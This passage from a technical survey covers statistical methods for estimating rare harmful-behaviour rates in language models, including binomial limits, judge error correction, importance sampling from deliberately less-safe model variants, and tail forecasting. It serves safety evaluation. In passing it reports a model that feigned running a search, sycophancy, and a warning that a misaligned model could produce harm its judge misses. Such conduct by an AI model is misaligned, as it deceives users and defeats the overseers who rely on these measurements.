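Computational geometry has a stronger notion of a weighted subset, the ε-coreset. *Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets* (Mustafa and Varadarajan, 2017) defines it as one that reproduces the total distance from the data to any candidate shape, such as a set of k cluster centres, with a relative error of at most ε. Suppose all harmless responses lie exactly on k points, and those points are the centres. Only the failures then add to the total distance, so a subset without any failures would give a total of zero, an error of 100%. A valid coreset must therefore keep some failures. But if the data also contain 105,000 unusual harmless responses about as far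 from the centres as the failures are, the failures contribute only about 0.1% of the total, and a coreset with a 1% error can leave them out.

Weights based on known selection probabilities are more useful for estimating a rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times (s^γ + c), where s is a classifier's risk score, γ controls how strongly the score counts, and c is a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. The estimate weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection. With the same number of labels, samples that used the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations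 as samples based on views alone.

Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5%, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. Dobi and colleagues monitor this with the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which at γ = 4 was about 1% of the number of items sampled. Making the classifier less accurate widened the intervals but left the estimates almost unbiased.

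The interval is unreliable if the judge finds no failures, because the usual formula then gives an estimate of zero and an interval of zero width. The evaluator needs a separate upper limit on the number of failures, which depends on the smallest selection probability of any response. For example, if each response is selected independently with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, finding no failures shows with 95% confidence that the full set contains at most about 3,000, however many high-risk responses the judge has read.

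### ε-nets and relative approximations

The methods so far do not guarantee that small groups will be represented in the subset, but computational geometry offers two kinds of subset with such a guarantee. Both start from a family of sets, called ranges, such as all balls in the embedding space. Mustafa and Varadarajan define an ε-net as a subset that contains at least one member of every range holding at least a fraction ε of the points. If the harmful responses were exactly those inside some ball, and a judge found no failure in an ε-net for balls, the failure rate would be below ε.

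An ε-net generally needs at least about 1/ε points. For example, if the response set is divided into 10,000 separate groups of about 105 responses each, and every group is a range, the net must contain at least one response from each group, or 10,000 in total. A subset of 1,024 reaches at most about a tenth of the groups. If the failures are equally likely to be any of the groups, a method with no information about which group they are has at most about a 10% chance of including one. KT-SPLIT has almost the same ceiling, so its low chance of keeping a failure is not specific to that algorithm. A classifier can exceed this limit because it uses information about harm, while diversity selection can do so only when the failures are unusual.

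The size of the net needed grows with the VC dimension of the family of ranges, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the ranges can pick out every possible subset. Balls in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. A uniform subsample is an ε-net with constant probability if it has roughly (VC dimension/ε) · ln(1/ε) points. For balls in a 768-dimensional embedding space and ε = 1/10,000, this is about 71 million points, far more than the million responses available.

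The evaluator can avoid this by naming the ranges in advance. Suppose the ranges are 1,000 categories of harm, each with 105 responses in the set. A uniform subsample of about 94,000 responses has a 95% probability of including at least one response from every category, regardless of the embedding. If there is only one category, 29,500 responses are enough for the same probability.

Real failures are unlikely to fill exactly one ball. If a ball also contains harmless responses, the one chosen from it for the net may be harmless. If the failures form 25 separate clusters, the largest might hold only one response in 250,000, and a net guaranteed to include a response from it generally needs about 250,000 responses.

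An ε-net shows only whether a large enough group exists, while a relative approximation also preserves the group's size. For a threshold p and a relative error δ, each range's share of the subset must differ from its share of the full set by at most δ times the full-set share, or by at most δ · p if the full-set share is below p. An ordinary approximation allows the same absolute error for every range, so to be accurate for ranges that hold one in 10,000 responses, it must meet the same tight error limit for ranges that hold half of them.

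This difference saves a lot of points. According to *Relative (p,ε)-Approximations in Geometry* (2009), a random sample is a relative approximation with constant probability if its size is of the order of

VC dimension · ln(1/p) / (δ² · p).

For an ordinary approximation with error δ · p, the general bound on the number of points has p² in the denominator and no logarithm. At p = 1/10,000, a relative approximation needs about a thousandth as many points. Its bound still has a factor of 1/p, which *Distribution-Sensitive Bounds on Relative Approximations of Geometric Ranges* (2019) explains is unavoidable because a relative approximation must also be a net.

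For many families, careful construction gives smaller approximations than random sampling. Mustafa and Varadarajan describe a method that repeatedly splits the points into two balanced halves and keeps one, as KT-SPLIT does, but with ranges in place of kernel functions. For half-spaces in d dimensions, it reduces the size of an ordinary approximation from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε^(2 − 2/(d + 1)). The exponent is 4/3 in the plane, which is a large saving, but 1.997 in 768 dimensions, which is almost no saving.

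A safety evaluator usually cares about one fixed set, the responses the judge would label harmful, and does not need a guarantee for every ball. In the running example, a uniform subsample of about 134,000 responses estimates the failure rate to within 50% of its true value in 95% of cases. This method needs no embedding or assumption about the shape of the harmful set, but judging the responses would take one person about 2,200 hours.

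## What does put a number on rare harmful behaviour?

The most direct method is to judge responses and count the failures. Suppose a judge reads n independent responses and finds no failure, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n if the failure rate is p. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

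p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n.

Statisticians call the 3/n limit the rule of three. This limit was far lower than the MMD certificate for the same number of responses.

The Clopper–Pearson limit extends the rule to samples that contain failures. If the judge finds k failures, the upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer would occur with probability 5%:

sum over i = 0, …, k of C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05,

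where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i responses out of n. An interval with a lower end as well allows 2.5% at each end. The limit uses exact binomial probabilities, so it is valid even when failures are too few for a normal approximation.

| Responses judged | 95% upper limit, no failures | One failure | Ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% (1 in 334) | 0.47% | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% (1 in 33,000) | 0.0047% | 0.017% |
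| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% (1 in 334,000) | 0.00047% | 0.0017% |

A small number of failures gives a wide interval for the failure rate. One failure among 1,024 randomly chosen responses is compatible with any rate from 0.0025% to 0.54%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that precise estimates of rare events need very large samples. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples.

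An evaluator who wants to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 responses should also consider the chance that a good model doesn't pass the test. With 30,000 responses and no failures allowed, a model that fails once in 100,000 responses passes 74% of the time. With 47,400 responses and one failure allowed, it passes 92% of the time, and a pass gives the same upper limit on the failure rate. The evaluator has to choose the plan before sampling, because someone who adds responses until the limit is low enough no longer has 95% confidence in it.

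The limit applies only to the pool the responses came from. If a million responses to 100 prompts contain no failure, the average failure rate on those prompts is probably below 3 in a million. But if the evaluator drew those 100 prompts at random from a larger pool, up to 3% of the prompts in that pool could still fail every time.

### Counting over real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI counted failures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated judge then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across four releases, the researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations and reported rates per 100,000 replies. For GPT-5.4, for example, they predicted disallowed self-harm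 content in 5.5 of every 100,000 replies, and the judge later found it in 3.7.

Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. A binomial interval covers only the randomness of sampling, so it does not account for these errors.

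They also tested for new kinds of misbehaviour, and set the lowest rate their audit should detect at 2.86 in 100,000. They assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times with probability 0.5%. The threshold is nearly seven times the rule-of-three limit for a sample of that size, because detecting a behaviour that wasn't specified in advance takes more than one example.

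For behaviours that never appeared, Williams and colleagues used (K + ½)/(N + 1) as the estimated rate, where K is the number of occurrences and N the sample size. This avoids an estimate of zero but is not an upper limit. With no failures in 700,000 replies, it gives 0.7 in a million, while the 95% upper limit is 4.3 in a million. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

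### Errors by the judge

Binomial limits assume a judge that makes no mistakes. Suppose the judge flags a share r of the real failures (its recall) and a share f of the harmless responses (its false-alarm rate). Dobi and colleagues give the share of responses that it flags as

measured rate = r · p + f · (1 − p).

When p is small, false alarms matter much more than misses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 examples. The judge missed 23.6% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. The table applies that miss rate and several false-alarm rates to the running example of 1,048,576 responses with 105 failures.

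| False-alarm rate | Real failures flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Measured rate (true rate 0.010%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 80 | 10 | 0.009% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 105 | 0.018% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,048 | 0.11% |
| 2.3% | 80 | 24,115 | 2.3% |

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the material being judged. Timm and colleagues judged responses to jailbreak attempts, which are hard to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judges on 6,442 human-verified samples from similar adversarial tests and found that they overstated the success of attacks and were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Ordinary conversations are easier to judge. The judge used by Williams and colleagues flagged self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 real replies, so its false-alarm rate for that category was at most about 0.004%. A judge with so few false alarms can measure a rate of one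 in 10,000, although it may still miss failures.

If an evaluator knows r and f, solving the equation for p corrects the measured rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in r and f, which the evaluator has to estimate from human labels.

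For rare failures, the correction needs an extremely accurate value of f. With a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, the measured rate is 2.300% for a model that never fails and 2.307% for one that fails once in 10,000 responses. To estimate that failure rate with a standard error of half its size, people would have to label about 16 million harmless responses to estimate f alone. They could get the same precision without an automated judge by labelling 40,000 random responses and counting the failures. In general, the correction needs fewer human labels than direct counting only if f is below about r² · p, so the judge's false alarms must be rarer than the failures.

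Having a person check every flagged response removes false alarms but not missed failures. If the judge has recall r and flags nothing in n responses, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes about 3/(r · n), or 3.9/n for the recall that Timm and colleagues measured. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that carry out transactions, reports a recall of about 0.2 over failure patterns, which would raise the limit to 15/n. It also argues that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have labelled some responses independently. This is consistent with the formula, since the limit grows without bound as r approaches zero.

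Recall and false-alarm rates can also differ between easy and difficult items, so Dobi and colleagues draw their human-checked items with the same random method as the main sample. They apply the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

### Importance sampling

Counting takes so many responses because nearly all of them are harmless. Importance sampling instead draws responses from a distribution in which failures are common, and corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate the failure rates of single prompts. They sampled k responses x₁, …, x_k from a version of the model that they had altered to be less safe. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, q(x) is the probability under the altered version, and h(x) is the harm indicator, the estimate is

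(1/k) · sum over i of h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The estimate weights each harmful response x by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the distribution being sampled. This makes the estimate correct on average. Response x has probability q(x) of being drawn and contributes h(x) · p(x)/q(x), so the q(x) cancels, and summing h(x) · p(x) over all responses gives the original model's failure rate. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every harmful response that the original model can produce.

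The variance of the estimate is

(1/k) · [sum over x of h(x) · p(x)²/q(x) − (failure rate)²].

The estimate's sampling error would be zero if the altered version produced only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model does. If only 30% of its responses were harmful, still in those proportions, 500 samples would estimate a true rate of one in 10,000 with a relative error of about 7%. Sampling from the original model would take about two million samples to reach the same precision.

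The variance becomes very large if the altered version rarely produces a kind of failure that makes up much of the original's failure rate. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, A with probability 0.00002 and B with probability 0.00008, and the altered version produces A with probability 0.3 but B with probability only 0.00001. In 99.5% of runs with 500 samples, B never appears and there is no sign of a problem. The estimate is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 0.0000014. In the remaining runs, a single B response has a weight of 8 and raises the estimate to at least 0.016, which is 160 times the true rate. The real standard error is 0.0011, two and a half times that of ordinary sampling.

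Long responses make this worse because the weight p(x)/q(x) is a product with one factor for each token. If every factor is 1.02, the weight of a 300-token response is about 380. Angell and colleagues reduce the mismatch by blending the altered version with the original, or by having the altered version begin a response and the original finish it, so that the factor for each token the original writes is 1.

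They tested the method on the models and requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. Estimates from 1,000 samples of the altered version mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples of the original. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and invented facts, with the largest gains where the behaviour was rarest.

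These checks do not extend to the lowest rates. Ten failures in 10,000 gives a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%, so the reference values are themselves rough, and Angell and colleagues left out requests where direct counting found no failure. Some of their published estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and no direct count could confirm those. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for one request and 14% for a paraphrase of it. The rule of three can't put an upper bound on the rate when importance sampling gives zero, because samples from the altered version may have missed the relevant failures.

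The judge's errors also affect the estimate. With enough samples, the estimate converges to the share of the original model's responses that the judge would flag, including false alarms. But if an evaluator needs only 500 responses, a person can read them all in about eight hours.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended importance sampling to much rarer events. Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to build the altered version, and these may be hard to find. Yang and colleagues use a smooth training signal instead, and limit how far the altered version can drift from the original when the weights become unstable. They tested more than 300 events with rates down to one in a billion, all with independently estimated reference rates. Among their most verifiable events, estimating the rates of those rarer than one in 10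 million took on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, even counting the training.

The accuracy is still modest. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the error with 128 samples stayed within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) in 95% of runs. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The events included the presence of particular tokens, which a program can check without error, so the results do not include a judge's mistakes.

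Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to prompts. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, with about 100,000 versions of each problem, and found that a few values caused most of the errors. In one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b involved a single fraction. A program learned to sample the error-prone versions more often, which cut the number of model runs needed for the same precision by a factor of up to 156. They also mixed in a fixed share of the original distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the most extreme weights described above. The method depends on finding some failures early, and they excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures.

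### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer who has tested only a thousand prompts may want to know how bad the worst of a million future prompts will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base such forecasts on each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. For harmful behaviour, this is the prompt's failure rate. The highest probabilities in a test set help predict the still higher ones in a larger set.

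Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, describes the few forms that the upper tail of a distribution can take under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and assume that the scores follow one of these forms, the Gumbel. The logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is then approximately a straight line, aψ + b, for high ψ, where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a.

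Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. If the highest probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁵ among 1,000, the factor is 5/6. The forecast exponent for 10,000 prompts is then about −4.2, which is a probability of roughly 7 × 10⁻⁵.

| Prompts | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
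| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 |

The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model generated 100,000 requests for each substance. To avoid sampling millions of responses, Jones and colleagues mostly computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes.

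The average error across all sample sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of the forecasts were wrong by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts tended to err towards caution, but 34% were too low and would have given a developer too favourable a picture. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

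The fixed sentence is a weak stand-in for harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the test covered one model and excluded substances for which at least one of the first 100 requests already succeeded at least half the time. They also note that the forecasts have no confidence intervals, depend on ten prompts, and assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The largest extrapolation was three orders of magnitude.

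Angell and colleagues later improved the input to these forecasts by replacing the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful response. They estimated rates for 7,725 paraphrased requests and used a random 30% to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results. This was an easier test of extrapolation, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and must have contained paraphrases of the same original requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues and trains agents, outside language modelling, to make their worst cases easier to forecast.

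### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Another approach divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a score measures how close an outcome is to failure, and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are rising levels of that score, with failure at L_K. Then

P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) · … · P(score ≥ L_K given score ≥ L_(K−1)).

A program samples many outcomes, keeps the highest-scoring 10%, and refills the set by making small random changes to copies of them, rejecting any change that drops the score below the lowest one kept. It repeats this until enough outcomes reach failure. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes nine steps, because each step covers a factor of ten. With 1,000 independent samples per step, the relative error would be about 28%. Ordinary sampling would need 12 billion samples for the same accuracy. In practice, the samples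 in each step are correlated, so the error is larger.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting to estimate probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The rare event is that a particular token becomes the model's most likely next token when the input is random. The score is the margin by which that token leads or trails its strongest competitor. A small change to a text can alter the score abruptly, so the method changes the model's internal activations instead. It draws these from a distribution fitted to real activations, and a poor fit biases the estimate.

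They also examine how to compare methods at such low probabilities. Squared error is useless here, because a method that always answers zero has an error of only 10⁻¹⁸ when the true probability is one in a billion. Errors in the logarithm treat all scales alike but become infinite for an estimate of zero, which some methods often give. For a true probability q and an estimate p, Parulekar and Liu propose the loss

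integral from q to p of (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt,

and multiply it by q^(α − 2) so that the same relative error has about the same penalty at every scale. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The parameter α sets the relative penalties for estimates that are too low and too high. At α = 1.5 they are nearly equal, while at α = 2 a tenfold underestimate has almost five times the penalty of a tenfold overestimate.

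This choice changed which method performed best. With nearly equal penalties, splitting had the lowest loss on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. A safety evaluator who mainly fears underestimates might therefore prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate.

The evidence comes from very small models, with one to four layers, and from single tokens rather than complete harmful responses. The reference values are also uncertain. At a probability of one in a billion, the 4.3 billion random inputs used to estimate them contain about four occurrences, which gives a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are diagnostic evidence and do not certify a limit on harm.

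Splitting can also work without access to a model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts step by step and scored only the responses, with as few as 200 model calls. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessively long responses and, in the open-weight models, repetitive ones. A program can compute a graded score for both behaviours, which splitting needs to set its intermediate levels. A judge that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" does not provide such a score. The prompts were also assembled artificially from another model's vocabulary, so the estimated probabilities do not apply to real use.

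### Access, assumptions and confidence limits

Which method an evaluator can use often depends on their access to the model. An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read responses cannot compute the weights that Angell and colleagues' method requires, whereas a developer can use any of the methods.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with a binomial limit | Responses | Random sample, accurate judge | Confidence limit |
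| Importance sampling over responses (Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | The altered version covers all important kinds of failure | Estimate |
| Importance sampling over prompts (Kim and colleagues) | Responses | Known prompt distribution, some failures found early | Estimate with confidence interval |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities or many responses per prompt | Gumbel tail, future prompts like the tested ones | Forecast |
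| Splitting in activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations | The fitted distribution matches real activations | Estimate |
| Splitting over prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Responses | Graded score, artificial prompts | Estimate |

Only the binomial limit holds for every pattern of failures. Kim and colleagues could check that their intervals contained the true rate about as often as intended, but only because they had run the models on every version of each problem. An evaluator with access to the weights can use importance sampling to find risky prompts, then count failures in the original model's responses wherever the estimated rate is high enough.

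A failure rate depends on both the model and the prompts, whichever method is used to estimate it. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially between prompt distributions. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the typical prediction error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Evaluators outside the company would usually have only the public conversations.

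Every estimate of harm also depends on what the judge counts as harmful. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful responses that a judge does not recognise. More samples would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal the harmful responses the judge misses.
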